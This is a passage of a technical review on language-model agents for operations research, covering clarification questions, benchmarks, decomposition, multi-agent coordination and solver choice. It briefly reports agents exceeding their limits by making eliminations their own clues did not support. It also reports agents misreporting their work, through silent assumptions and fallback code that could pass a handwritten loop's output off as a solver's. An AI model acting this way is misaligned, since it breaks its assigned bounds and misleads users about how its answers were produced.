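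An agent succeeded on a case if it asked about every important missing fact. These included facts that change the problem itself, such as whether a vehicle must return to its starting point, and facts without which the formulation is materially incomplete, such as whether unmet demand costs anything. With free-form questions, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 58 percent of runs and the other three models in 47 to 50 percent. The models asked only 2.5 to 3.9 questions per run on average. They also made silent assumptions, treating an unconfirmed fact as settled, about once every two runs.

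Ge and colleagues then tried several ways of improving one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. One came from *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a system with a separate interview agent that asks at most one question per turn. Modelling starts only when the objective, decisions, constraints and data needs are clear. Another was their own method, InterOPT. It lists gaps in the description, including any doubt about whether a condition is a rule or a preference, then drafts three questions about them and chooses one. In the multiple-choice format, each question came with three suggested answers, and most methods also let the client write a correction.

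| Method | Question format | Success (%) | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | free | 47.2 | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Plain agent with a reviewer that can refuse to let it stop | free | 49.4 | 5.6 | 0.42 |
| InterOPT | free | 53.8 | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| ORPilot's interview | free | 58.3 | 4.9 | 0.27 |
| Plain agent | multiple choice | 50.6 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| InterOPT | multiple choice | 67.5 | 10.0 | 0.37 |

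The main weakness is stopping too early. In the free format, InterOPT declared itself ready to model in nearly all of its 500 runs, and a language-model judge considered 41 percent of the runs premature. Adding a reviewer for this decision gained only about two points. ORPilot's interview instructions did better than InterOPT with about the same number of questions, so a more elaborate system isn't always necessary. InterOPT had the advantage in the multiple-choice format, but it asked four times as many questions, which a busy client might not answer. The experiment ended before any agent wrote a formulation, so it doesn't show how many of the missed facts would have led to a wrong solution.

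If a client will answer only a few questions, the agent should start with those that could change the solution most. In the four-item problem, the question about A1 and B2 could wait at a capacity of 10 but would be urgent at 19. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) applies this principle to missing numbers such as costs and capacities. It ranks its questions by how uncertain each value is and by a solver-based estimate of how strongly that value affects the current model. On 1,723 problems with numbers removed, SAILOR asked between 1.4 and 5.7 questions on average, depending on the benchmark, and reached the correct objective value in 27 to 88 percent of cases. Its simulated client always knew the exact number, which real clients often don't.

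### A test with real projects

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the whole job, from a client's first brief to a finished plan. Its 31 tasks come from paid projects in ten industrial settings, including food production, coal blending, warehouse picking and bike sharing. The projects were worth $3.68 million in total and lasted 4.7 months on average. Experts removed identifying details but kept the clients' terminology, data formats and ambiguities. Each agent received a short brief and the data files, and could ask a simulated client up to 200 questions, at any stage.

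The simulated client supplies facts about the business from a catalogue, but no expertise in operations research. For each question, one language model selects the relevant entries, ordinary code blocks anything a client would not know and allows at most three new facts, and another language model writes the reply. With this design, 32 of 1,020 test replies were incomplete, unsupported or out of role. When a single model was given the whole problem statement and answered directly, 28 percent of its replies to ordinary questions disclosed something they shouldn't have or gave advice outside the client's role.

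Hidden code checked each submitted plan against the client's requirements and recalculated its objective value. The plans were compared with the solution that human experts had delivered in the original project and the client had accepted.

For task i, let Fᵢ be 1 if the agent's solution passes the check on every test case and 0 otherwise. Let Qᵢ be the agent's objective value divided by the experts', or the inverse when the aim is to minimise, so that 1 means equal to the experts. The score, called Deployment-Adjusted Quality, is the average over the N tasks:

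DAQ = (1/N) Σ FᵢQᵢ = share of feasible deliveries × average quality of the feasible ones

If the four-item problem were one of the tasks, choosing A1 and A2 would score 42/46, or 0.91. Choosing A1, A2 and B1, worth 58, would score 0 because the load is overweight.

Eleven models attempted every task five times, with these average results:

| Model | Feasible deliveries (%) | Quality of feasible deliveries (% of experts) | Score (%) |
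|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 100.6 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6 | 100.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.7 | 99.1 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4 | 100.0 | 77.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 74.2 | 98.2 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7 | 99.4 | 69.3 |
| Hy4 preview | 66.5 | 100.6 | 66.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 65.2 | 99.5 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6 | 101.0 | 63.2 |
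| Hy3 | 45.2 | 96.9 | 43.8 |

The agents' feasible plans were about as good as the experts'. Most of the points they lost were on plans that broke a requirement. Grok 4.6 scored 13.45 points below the experts, and infeasible plans account for 11.61 of those points, or about 86 percent. The scoring rule contributes to this result, because a plan that narrowly breaks one constraint in one test case scores the same as no plan. The quality column covers different tasks for each model, so GLM-5.3-Flash's 101 percent doesn't show that it is a better optimiser than Grok 4.6, which delivered feasible plans far more often.

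All of these results come from coding agents running in Claude Code, a harness (software that gives a model access to files and a command line). The study did not compare single agents with teams, so it shows where the work fails but not whether dividing it would help. The results also depended on the harness. When Wang, Liu and colleagues ran three of the models in another harness, Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol's result rose from 85.0 to 93.6 percent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 69.3 to 78.3, while GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 63.2 to 34.4.

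### When the agents asked and what they got wrong

Depending on the model, 87 to 98 percent of questions came before the agent had written any code to solve the task, although the client was available throughout. Later questions were sometimes more likely to resolve an issue. Experts counted a question as resolving an issue only if the agent had a concrete problem, acted on the answer and then confirmed that the problem was gone. Of the questions asked before any code, 11 to 37 percent met this standard, depending on the model. So did about 56 percent of the questions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked between its first partial plan and a complete one, and about 71 percent of those Hy4 preview asked when it had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks.

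This comparison is biased towards late questions, because there were few of them and these are the most favourable examples. An early question about a business rule also counts as unresolved even if the answer prevented a mistake. Still, some gaps become visible only when a plan looks odd, which is a reason to keep the interview open after modelling starts.

The experts also sorted the confirmed errors into eight categories by where each one began. The examples below apply the categories to the four-item problem:

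| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem understanding | The agent works out how many bags all four items need. |
| Data and parameters | It reads the values as weights. |
| Representation of decisions | It allows half an item. |
| Static constraints | It omits the rule about A1 and B2. |
| Changes over time | When packing a bag every day, it forgets the items left over from the day before. |
| Uncertainty and available information | It plans with weights that nobody will know until after packing. |
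| Objective and preferences | It treats a wish as a hard rule. |
| Implementation and delivery | Its loop skips the last item, or it saves the plan in the wrong format. |

Implementation and delivery was the largest category of error for only two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, and made up about a third of each model's errors. Mistakes in static constraints made up 43 percent of Claude Opus 5's errors. Mistakes in handling changes over time made up 29 percent of Hy4 preview's errors and 26 percent of GLM-5.3-Flash's. For Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, about 70 percent of the errors concerned either the objective or uncertainty. That share is probably raised by six of the 31 tasks, which require a particular treatment of uncertainty in bike sharing that experts check by reading the agents' code. One run can contain several errors, so these figures show what needs correcting, not how likely each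 error is to spoil a delivery.

Agents often failed to investigate important uncertainties. The experts identified points where an agent could have done so, such as after an unexpectedly infeasible result. A full investigation required a testable hypothesis, an explanation, an experiment, an interpretation of the result and a change based on it. Completion rates ranged from 24 percent (Muse Spark 1.3) to 45 percent (Grok 4.6). GPT-5.6 Sol formed no testable hypothesis in 41 percent of cases but still had the second-highest score, so a model can produce good plans without much visible investigation.

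In 39 percent of the tasks, the human experts' programs guided the search with a simpler objective than the client's. The agents' programs did so in 26 percent. A simpler objective can make a large problem manageable, but someone still has to judge the final plan by the client's objective.

### How wording changes the formulation

Two descriptions of the same problem should lead to equivalent formulations. More complicated prose seems to lower accuracy only a little. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, wrote easy, moderate and hard descriptions of the same instances, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was about equally accurate on all three. Adding a constant to the objective also made almost no difference.

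Accuracy fell when they added simple constraints. In a packing problem, for example, the new conditions were that exactly one of items 1 and 2 must go in, and that packing item 3 reduces the capacity by 2 kg:

x₁ + x₂ = 1 and Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ C − 2x₃

These conditions need no new variables and hardly change the mathematical difficulty, yet the model often left such constraints out. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar textbook versions of a problem. If so, naming the problem type, as Opt-Verifier does, helps the model include the standard constraints but may also lead it to overlook the unusual ones.

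Changing the story does more damage than complicating the prose. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, took Sudoku and ten problems from a public library. They moved each to a new setting, then added a distracting sentence. Three models, all now old, had one attempt each at writing a MiniZinc formulation. The table shows how many of the 11 formulations addressed the right problem:

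| Description | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New setting and distracting sentence | 2 | 3 | 5 |

One of the original problems was to schedule the production of cars with different options. When the cars became knapsacks with different accessories, all three models replaced the separate demand for each type with a single total. The models still handled Sudoku correctly when it was reworded as a puzzle about queens on a chessboard, but adding the word "maximise" led all three to treat it as an optimisation problem. Models coped with rewording much better when the description contained an explicit mathematical formula.

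Some of the distracting sentences are arguably real requirements. In one problem, a coordinator "wants each team to be as interdisciplinary as possible", and Pellegrino and Mauro counted formulations that enforced this as wrong. A client who wrote that sentence would probably mean it, at least as a preference. The test did not allow clarifying questions, so part of the drop in the last row is due to that restriction rather than to misreading.

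The order of the requirements can also matter. When Sharma and Sharma varied one feature of their scheduling problems at a time, shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect. But their models wrote schedules directly, so the order may have affected the models' search for a schedule more than their interpretation of the text.

Vague descriptions also make the results less repeatable. *BBOWP-Bench* (2026) covers problems whose objective has no known formula, and for one of them GPT-5.2 wrote three formulations at each level of detail. All three received the same score with the most informative description, but the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.28 with less informative ones. This is a single example, but it suggests an easy way to find gaps in a description, which is to formulate the problem several times and compare the results. If one run makes "should not go together"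 a hard rule and another makes it a penalty, the agent can ask the client which is meant. The comparison can't detect an assumption that every run makes.

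## Splitting a large instance into smaller problems

Splitting an instance produces several smaller problems, each with its own share of the data, and the system then has to combine their solutions. This differs from dividing the modelling work among agents, which still leaves one formulation for a solver to handle in one run. Splitting can help when the whole instance doesn't fit in a model's context or when a solver makes too little progress on it in the time available. It may also be unavoidable, for example when two companies have to agree on a plan but won't show each other their costs.

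### Independent parts and shared limits

Parts are independent if no constraint involves variables from more than one part and the objective is a sum with a separate term for each part. For example, two depots are independent if each fills its own bag from its own stock. Solving each part separately and adding the values then gives the optimum for the whole. This can greatly reduce the search, since one group of sixty items has over 500 million times as many possible selections as two independent groups of thirty combined.

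The four-item problem doesn't split so neatly. Put A1 and A2 in group A and B1 and B2 in group B, and write v and w for the value and weight of what each group packs:

- maximise v(A) + v(B)
- subject to w(A) + w(B) ≤ 10
- and never A1 with B2

The objective can be split by group, but both constraints link the groups. The capacity is a shared limit, and the ban on combining A1 with B2 is a cross-part rule. An objective can also link parts, as when the slowest station on an assembly line sets the line's output.

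### Dividing the capacity

The simplest way to separate the groups is to give each a fixed share of the capacity. With 5 units each, group A can pack only A2 (A1 weighs 6) and group B does best with B1, so the total is 12 + 16 = 28. Moving a single unit from B to A recovers the optimum of 46. These are all the whole-number splits:

| Capacity for A | Capacity for B | Best for A | Best for B | Total value |
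|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 or 9 | nothing | B1, B2 | 31 |
| 2 or 3 | 8 or 7 | nothing | B1 | 16 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 or 5 | A2 | B1 | 28 |
| **6** | **4** | **A1** | **B1** | **46** |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 3, 2 or 1 | A1 | nothing | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | A1, A2 | nothing | 42 |

A solver would report "optimal" for both groups in every row, so the statuses don't show that 28 is a poor total. Small adjustments don't always help either. Moving one unit to group B from a split of 10 and 0 lowers the total from 42 to 30, so a coordinator that keeps only improvements would stay at 42. Trying every split is easy here, but ten groups can share 100 units in more than four trillion ways.

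The cross-part rule causes a different problem. At a capacity of 15, giving 6 units to group A and 9 to group B yields A1 from A and both B1 and B2 from B. This load weighs 15 and is worth 61. Each group's selection satisfies the rules that can be checked within that group, but the combined load breaks the cross-part rule because it contains both A1 and B2. The best permitted load is worth 58 and requires giving A 10 or 11 units and B the rest. A system that divides the capacity therefore has to check the combined load against the full list of rules.

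### Charging for the capacity

Instead of giving out shares, a coordinator can charge every group the same price per unit of weight. Each group then packs whatever is worth more than its charge. At a price of 3.5:

| Item | Value | Charge | Value after charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| A2 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| B1 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| B2 | 15 | 17.5 | −2.5 |

Group A packs A1 and group B packs B1, which together weigh exactly 10. The same figures prove that this load is optimal. The value of any load equals the charges on it plus what remains after the charges. A load that fits weighs at most 10, so its charges come to at most 35. What remains is at most 9 from group A and 2 from group B. No permitted load can be worth more than 35 + 9 + 2 = 46, which is the value of A1 with B1. The calculation ignores the rule about A1 and B2, but the proof still holds because leaving out a rule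 cannot lower the bound, and this load obeys the rule.

The coordinator finds the price by trial and error. At a price of 2, all four items are worth packing and weigh 19, so the price must rise. At 4.5, only A1 is worth packing, which leaves 4 units unused, so the price can fall. Any price between 3 and 4 gives the right load. This method is called Lagrangian decomposition, and *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) describes it as updating prices in response to violated constraints. The groups only have to report how much capacity they want at each price, and never have to reveal their items to each other.

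A cross-part rule can also have a penalty. Suppose the capacity is 15, weight has no penalty, and packing A1 or B2 carries a penalty of 20 each. The adjusted values are then 10 for A1, 12 for A2, 16 for B1 and −5 for B2. Since the rule allows at most one of A1 and B2, the penalties remove at most 20 from the value of any permitted load. Its original value is therefore at most 20 + 10 + 12 + 16 = 58, which A1, A2 and B1 achieve.

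Prices can fail when items are indivisible. At a capacity of 9, the best load is B1 with B2, worth 31. But A1 offers more value per unit of weight than either, so any price low enough for group B to pack both of its items also makes A1 worth packing. The lowest upper bound that any price gives is 42, which is 11 more than the best load is worth. A system would have to find the best load some other way and close the gap by further search, such as branch-and-bound.

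Benders decomposition, another standard method, puts the shared decisions in a main problem, to which it adds constraints returned by the subproblems. Agents could also design methods like these for a new problem, and *DecompGym* (2026) is a benchmark for that task.

### Improving one region at a time

Large neighbourhood search avoids the problem of fitting separate solutions together by keeping a complete solution throughout and reworking a small region of it in each round. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGON*, use language-model agents both to choose the region and to solve it:

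1. **Start.** A quick heuristic builds a full solution. For bin packing, for example, it takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each in the first bin with room.
2. **Select.** A decomposer agent reads the data and the current solution and names up to 20 cities or items that could be better placed.
3. **Freeze the rest.** In a tour, each unselected stretch becomes a fixed link that the new route must contain, with no stops added along it. In a bin, the unselected items become one bulky item with their combined weight.
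4. **Solve.** A reconstructor agent solves the small problem under these boundary conditions. If a checker finds the result infeasible, the next prompt includes the failed attempt and the reason.
5. **Reassemble.** The system puts the new piece back if it is better. It occasionally accepts a worse one, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the loss and T is a setting, because a temporary loss can open the way to a better solution.

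The loop stops after five rounds in a row without improvement or after an hour.

The choice of region can determine whether the solution improves. Suppose the four-item problem starts with B1 and B2 in the bag, together worth 31. If the decomposer selects B2, the frozen B1 leaves room for 6 units, and the reconstructor can replace B2 with A1, raising the total to 46. If it selects B1 instead, the frozen B2 leaves room for only 5 units, which rules out A1, so no improvement is possible.

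Chen, Wu and colleagues tested DRAGON with GPT-4o on 77 travelling-salesman problems, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They compared it with ReEvo, in which a language model writes heuristic code in advance. The table shows the average gaps as reported and average times calculated from the results for individual instances. ReEvo's times exclude the time spent developing the heuristic.

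| Cities | DRAGON: gap (%) | DRAGON: minutes | ReEvo: gap (%) | ReEvo: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 500 | 9.7 | 29 | 8.2 | under 1 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 11.2 | 36 | 16.6 | under 1 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 15.2 | 28 | 18.2 | 2 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 19.4 | 43 | 21.2 | 3 |
| 5,000 to 20,000 | 15.4 | 33 | 18.6 | 64 |

DRAGON was better than ReEvo above 500 cities, but both did badly compared with specialised software, which found optimal tours for these instances years ago. On delivery problems with vehicles of limited capacity, DRAGON was again worse than ReEvo below 500 customers and better above. With 5,000 customers, DRAGON's gap was 6.5 percent and ReEvo's was 11.2 percent. OR-Tools found no feasible routes within an hour on any of these delivery problems, even those with about 110 customers. That is surprising for a library built for such tasks, and may reflect how it was set up.

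Packing went much better. On bin-packing problems with 5,000 items, DRAGON came within 0.33 percent of a lower bound in about eight minutes, while ReEvo came within 3.46 percent in about one. Chen, Wu and colleagues also compared DRAGON with CP-SAT on ten problems of assigning items to several knapsacks, four of which are shown here:

| Items | Knapsacks | DRAGON: gap (%) | DRAGON: time | CP-SAT: gap (%) | CP-SAT: time |
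|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 393 | 5 | 0.51 | 6 min | 0 | 3 s |
| 3,594 | 20 | 0.04 | 3 min | 0 | 80 s |
| 10,729 | 80 | 0.05 | 4 min | 0.03 | 1 h |
| 30,018 | 100 | 0.02 | 3 min | 3.25 | 1 h |

CP-SAT had a smaller gap than DRAGON on nine of the ten problems, and DRAGON had the smaller gap on the largest. The times are not quite comparable, since CP-SAT spends part of its hour trying to prove optimality. DRAGON does not prove how good its solutions are, and the gaps in the table rely on bounds from a solver.

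It is also unclear how much the agents added to the starting solutions. On four of the tours, Chen, Wu and colleagues replaced each agent in turn with something simpler. The average gaps, in percent, were:

| Region selected by | Region solved by a solver | Region solved by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Fixed rule | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Language model | 9.5 | 9.7 |

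The language model was slightly better than the alternatives at choosing regions, and the solver was slightly better than the language model at solving them. On a tour of 1,060 cities, when the language model chose the regions, the gap was 10.961 percent for every solving method. The most likely explanation is that none of the methods improved the starting tour.

Splitting an instance this way makes it easier to solve, but the decomposer still has to read the whole instance. One run on 15,112 cities used 3.9 million input tokens, and an instance with 11,849 cities exceeded DeepSeek-R1's input limit. In a comparison on five tours, GPT-4.1 took 6 minutes on average and GPT-4o took 37, and GPT-4.1 also had the smaller gap. The small regions reflect a belief that language models cannot directly solve problems with more than about 30 cities. All of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and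 current models may well be able to solve larger problems.

### Splitting the algorithm

*Know the Ropes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the instance whole and splits a known algorithm into steps that a weak model can carry out. To pack a single knapsack, it uses dynamic programming, which keeps a list of every combination of weight and value reached so far. In the four-item problem without the rule about A1 and B2, the list starts with (0, 0). A1 adds (6, 30), and A2 then adds (4, 12) and (10, 42). Adding B1 to (10, 42) would give (14, 58), which is too heavy.

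For each item in turn, a worker agent adds the item to every entry, and a trimmer agent deletes entries above the capacity and any duplicates. Ordinary code merges the result with the old list. At the end, a reporter agent picks the highest value. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, from 2024:

| Method | Correct with 3 items (%) | Correct with 8 items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 60 | 0 |
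| Three agents | 18 | 4 |
| Three agents, with the trimmer fine-tuned | 95 | 70 |

At first, splitting the algorithm made results on the smallest problems much worse. The cause was the trimmer, which was right 54 percent of the time on lists of up to eight entries and 5 percent of the time on lists of 25 to 32. It runs once per item, so with three items it would get every round right about 16 percent of the time (0.54³). Fine-tuning it on 1,200 examples raised its accuracy to 95 percent on the short lists and 67 percent on the long ones.

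Li, Li and colleagues then used o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, to assign jobs to workers at the lowest total cost. Their agents followed the Hungarian algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the table of costs until it contains a zero for each worker in a different column. Those zeros mark the best assignment. The hardest step was to cover all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible, and the agent responsible for it was right 84 percent of the time on the larger tables. The researchers split this step between two new agents, the first of which finds the largest set of zeros with no two in the same row or column. Both new agents were right at least 97 percent of the time.

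| Jobs | One direct call (%) | Five agents (%) | Six agents, after the further split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 | 98 | about 100 |
| 9 | 37 | 88 | about 100 |
| 12 | 21 | 78 | 97 |
| 15 | 3 | 56 | 84 |

This makes little sense as a way to solve these problems, because one line of code can compare weights with a limit without error, and OR-Tools supplied the correct answers for the experiment. The useful design lesson is that splitting a problem helps only if each step is reliable enough to be repeated many times, so developers should test every step separately before adding agents.

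### When no agent has the whole problem

DRAGON and Know the Ropes both have a controlling program that holds the complete solution. Coordination is harder when agents hold different parts of the problem and have to exchange information to reach a joint answer.

*On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir) tested this with a logic puzzle about four houses, each with a different resident, colour, pet and drink. One agent held the clues that link two facts (Alice lives in the red house), another held the clues about position (the green house is immediately to the right of the blue one), and the third held the exclusions (David is not in the first house). A language-model planner could see a shared record of the remaining possibilities but not the clues. In each round, it chose which agent to consult and what to ask about. The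 three agents were either language models or programs written in the logic language Prolog.

| Agents | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Unsupported eliminations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in plain English | 48 | 13 | 4 | solved |
| Language models, clues in Prolog style | 40 | 14 | 12 | solved |
| Prolog programs | 31 | 5 | 0 | stagnated |

Stagnation means that the shared record has stopped changing. The software ends a run after a set number of consecutive rounds without progress. The Prolog programs made no invalid deductions, but the planner kept repeating similar queries that produced nothing new. This was a planning failure, because the puzzle can be solved by a chain of deductions that each need only one agent's clues and the record so far. Asking every agent about every open question in a fixed rotation should therefore be enough in principle.

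The language models succeeded partly by breaking the rules of the test. They made unsupported eliminations, which are boundary violations where an agent removes a possibility that its own clues don't exclude. These guesses did no lasting harm in this puzzle, but in an optimisation problem they could remove the best solution without warning. The evidence is thin because it comes from one puzzle and mostly from single runs. Osama and colleagues also report that once they added checks on the planner's plans, it solved the puzzle with Prolog agents.

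Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, removed the central planner as well. Each agent is a node in a network and can exchange messages only with its neighbours, in a fixed number of rounds. All agents send at the same time, so a reply arrives one round later. A run counts as a success only if the whole network's answer is correct. The table gives success rates in networks of 4 to 16 agents, for three models from early 2025:

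| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: all choose the same value | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Leader election: exactly one agent leads | 89 | 96 | 69 |
| Matching: form pairs until no two neighbours are both unpaired | 75 | 55 | 36 |
| Vertex cover: choose coordinators so that every link has one, with none to spare | 73 | 40 | 16 |
| Colouring: neighbours join different groups | 62 | 58 | 32 |

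Larger networks did worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested with up to 100 agents, solved almost nothing at that size. Most local choices can be sound even when the whole fails. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's colouring runs, 96 percent of neighbouring pairs were in different groups on average, but only 62 percent of the networks were free of conflicts. (Random choices would also satisfy well over half of the pairs.)

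The transcripts show how decisions that are sensible locally can fail in combination. In one matching task, two neighbouring agents each told the other in the second round that it was pairing with someone else. Both of those pairings fell through, but the two agents relied on the old messages, never contacted each other again, and finished unpaired. In another run, four agents were all connected to one another, and three had agreed that there should be three coordinators. In the last round, the fourth agent wrongly announced that it was the centre of a star-shaped network and should be the only coordinator. Two agents accepted this, and the final answer left several links uncovered. In some other runs, the agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out.

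*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result. Its agents found suitable communication patterns but failed to turn the information they exchanged into correct answers, and performance collapsed as tasks became harder and the number of agents grew. Decentralised agents can do well on some problems, though. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 agents divided up destinations on a grid without a central planner, and their completion times were close to those of an optimal solver. Their structured prompts stated the relevant quantities explicitly.

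Giving agents a fixed procedure appears to help a great deal. *Scalable and Accurate Graph Reasoning with LLM-based Multi-Agents* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) also assigns one agent to each node of a graph, but a master agent gives them all the same algorithm, which specifies what each node stores, how it starts, what it sends, how it updates and when it stops. For shortest paths, a node can store its best known distance from the start and update it whenever a neighbour reports a shorter route. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy on problems with fast exact algorithms, and its system handled graphs of up to 1,000 nodes, despite using models from 2024 or earlier. Its tasks differ from those in AgentsNet, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference in results.

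### A valid part that responds wrongly

One faulty part can spoil the result even when the procedure is sound. Suppose the code for group B in the four-item problem adds the price of weight to each item's value instead of subtracting it. Testing group B alone at a price of zero does not reveal the error. During coordination, group B selects both of its items at every price, and total demand stays above 10 until the price passes 5, where group A drops A1. The bag then holds B1 and B2, a feasible load worth 31 instead of 46.

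Xu and colleagues built OptiLoop to catch such errors when a retailer and a supplier must agree on order quantities without revealing their costs. Each repeatedly proposes a plan, and a coordinator adjusts the prices and adds a penalty for departing from the average of the two proposals. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) writes the supplier's program from a description, while the retailer's is a trusted, handwritten program. OptiLoop briefly runs the two together and checks for signs of trouble, such as orders that move in the wrong direction when the price changes. It then repairs the code or rewrites the formulation. The quantities are continuous, so these are not combinatorial problems, but the same kind of error can occur in any system that coordinates through prices.

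Xu and colleagues ran each of four versions five times on 40 test scenarios. They counted the supplier's program as correct if its objective value was within 0.1 percent of a reference program's, and the joint plan as correct if its value was within 0.1 percent of the joint optimum.

| Version | Supplier's program correct (%) | Joint plan correct (%) | Seconds per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate only | 45.0 | 48.0 | 36 |
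| Add tests of the program alone | 66.0 | 68.5 | 51 |
| Add the trial coordination and repair | 80.0 | 80.0 | 95 |
| Add lessons from earlier scenarios | 93.0 | 89.0 | 67 |

In one scenario, each warehouse received 25 units of every product per week, and the description also gave a cost for making them. The generated program treated production as an additional source of stock, so the solver could set production to zero, ship the units that arrived anyway and avoid the production cost. The program ran and returned feasible orders, and its constraints looked reasonable. OptiLoop exposed the error by solving the supplier's problem at order levels of 30 and 80 units. The supplier appeared better off when it had to ship more. Inspecting the code without running the coordination left the objective 89.9 percent from the reference, while using the evidence from the trial run led to a corrected formulation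 with no gap.

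## Choosing and calling a solver or code library

Once an agent has a formulation, it can pass it to an exact solver, call a tested algorithm from a library, or write its own heuristic. The right choice depends on the problem's structure and size, and on whether the client needs a proof.

### Structure, size and proof

A library call is enough when the problem is a standard one with a fast exact algorithm, such as finding the shortest route through a road network. But a single extra requirement can make that call inadequate. A toll budget, for example, makes the route problem NP-hard, and an ordinary shortest-path function has no input for it. An agent that calls the function anyway gets a valid path that may exceed the budget, with no warning. The agent should therefore check every requirement against the function's documentation first.

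An exact solver handles unusual rules better, because each rule can be added as a constraint. It is also the usual choice when the client needs a proof, since a heuristic can fail to find a schedule even when one exists.

The kind of solver matters too. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that constraint-programming solvers came closest to the best known job-shop schedules on medium and large instances. Integer-programming solvers did comparably well only on small ones. In a separate comparison on 332 instances, the constraint-programming solvers OptalCP and CP Optimizer proved optimality on the most instances, but Hexaly, a commercial solver that relies partly on local search, found the best schedules for problems with tens of thousands of operations. The choice of solver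 may therefore depend on whether the client needs a proof of optimality or a good schedule for a huge factory.

| | Library algorithm | Exact solver | Heuristic written by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | a standard problem with no extra rules | interacting or unusual rules | instances on which solvers make too little progress |
| Proof | yes, if the algorithm is exact | yes, if the solver finishes | only if the solution matches a separate bound |
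| Typical failure | a requirement that the function ignores | a wrong formulation or a faulty call | an infeasible solution or a timeout |

In *OR-License*, the test based on paid projects, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that agents used a general-purpose solver less often than human experts did, in 78.0 percent of tasks compared with 93.5 percent. Agents more often built solutions by greedy or other fixed rules, in 29.6 percent of tasks compared with 19.4 percent for experts. Some tasks count toward both methods because a program can generate candidates by rule and then use a solver to choose among them.

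The language in which an agent addresses the solver also affects the result. In the comparison on 4,577 instances, Wang, Song and colleagues used CP-SAT both through its Python interface and through MiniZinc. The table shows the percentage of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds:

| Program | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 29 | 63 | 61 |
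| CP-SAT through Python | 44 | 70 | 72 |
| CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 30 | 52 | 54 |

The solver is the same in the last two rows, so the difference comes from the code around it. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute it to the models' greater familiarity with Python. But when a MiniZinc program did return a solution, the solution was wrong only 8 to 11 percent of the time, slightly less often than with the Python interface. MiniZinc may therefore suit users who prefer no answer to a wrong one.

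The researchers also had to forbid two model behaviors that can undermine a solver's guarantee. The models often set their own time limits, which cut the search short. They also wrote fallback code that passed hard instances to a handwritten Python loop when the CP-SAT call failed. Without a record of which code produced the answer, a user could mistake the loop's output for the solver's.

### A library of tested algorithms

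*MA-GTS* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a multi-agent system built around a library of graph algorithms. Three agents extract the background, the graph and the objective from a problem description. A fourth converts the graph into a standard list of connections. A fifth chooses an algorithm from a knowledge base that lists each algorithm's running time and suitable graph size. A sixth calls that algorithm's code.

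Yuan and colleagues tested it on delivery routes, Wi-Fi channels and the placement of network monitors. These are everyday versions of the travelling-salesman, graph-colouring and vertex-cover problems. The graphs had 8 to 25 nodes, and the descriptions contained irrelevant detail. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| System | Routes | Channels | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 2.5 | 23.4 | 0.3 |
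| o3-mini, direct answer | 11.8 | 80.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the library alone | 30.8 | 39.0 | 4.6 |
| MA-GTS without the extraction agents | 12.5 | 42.2 | 14.6 |
| MA-GTS without the conversion and selection agents | 7.8 | 37.1 | 12.8 |
| Full MA-GTS, on GPT-4o-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

Correct library code was not enough on its own. With only the library, GPT-4o-mini struggled to call the algorithms properly on graphs of more than 10 nodes, and the average error rate was 75 percent. Without the conversion and selection agents, the error rate was only 1 percent, yet most answers were wrong. The error rate therefore seems to count failed runs rather than wrong answers. If so, nearly all of those wrong answers came from runs that reported no error.

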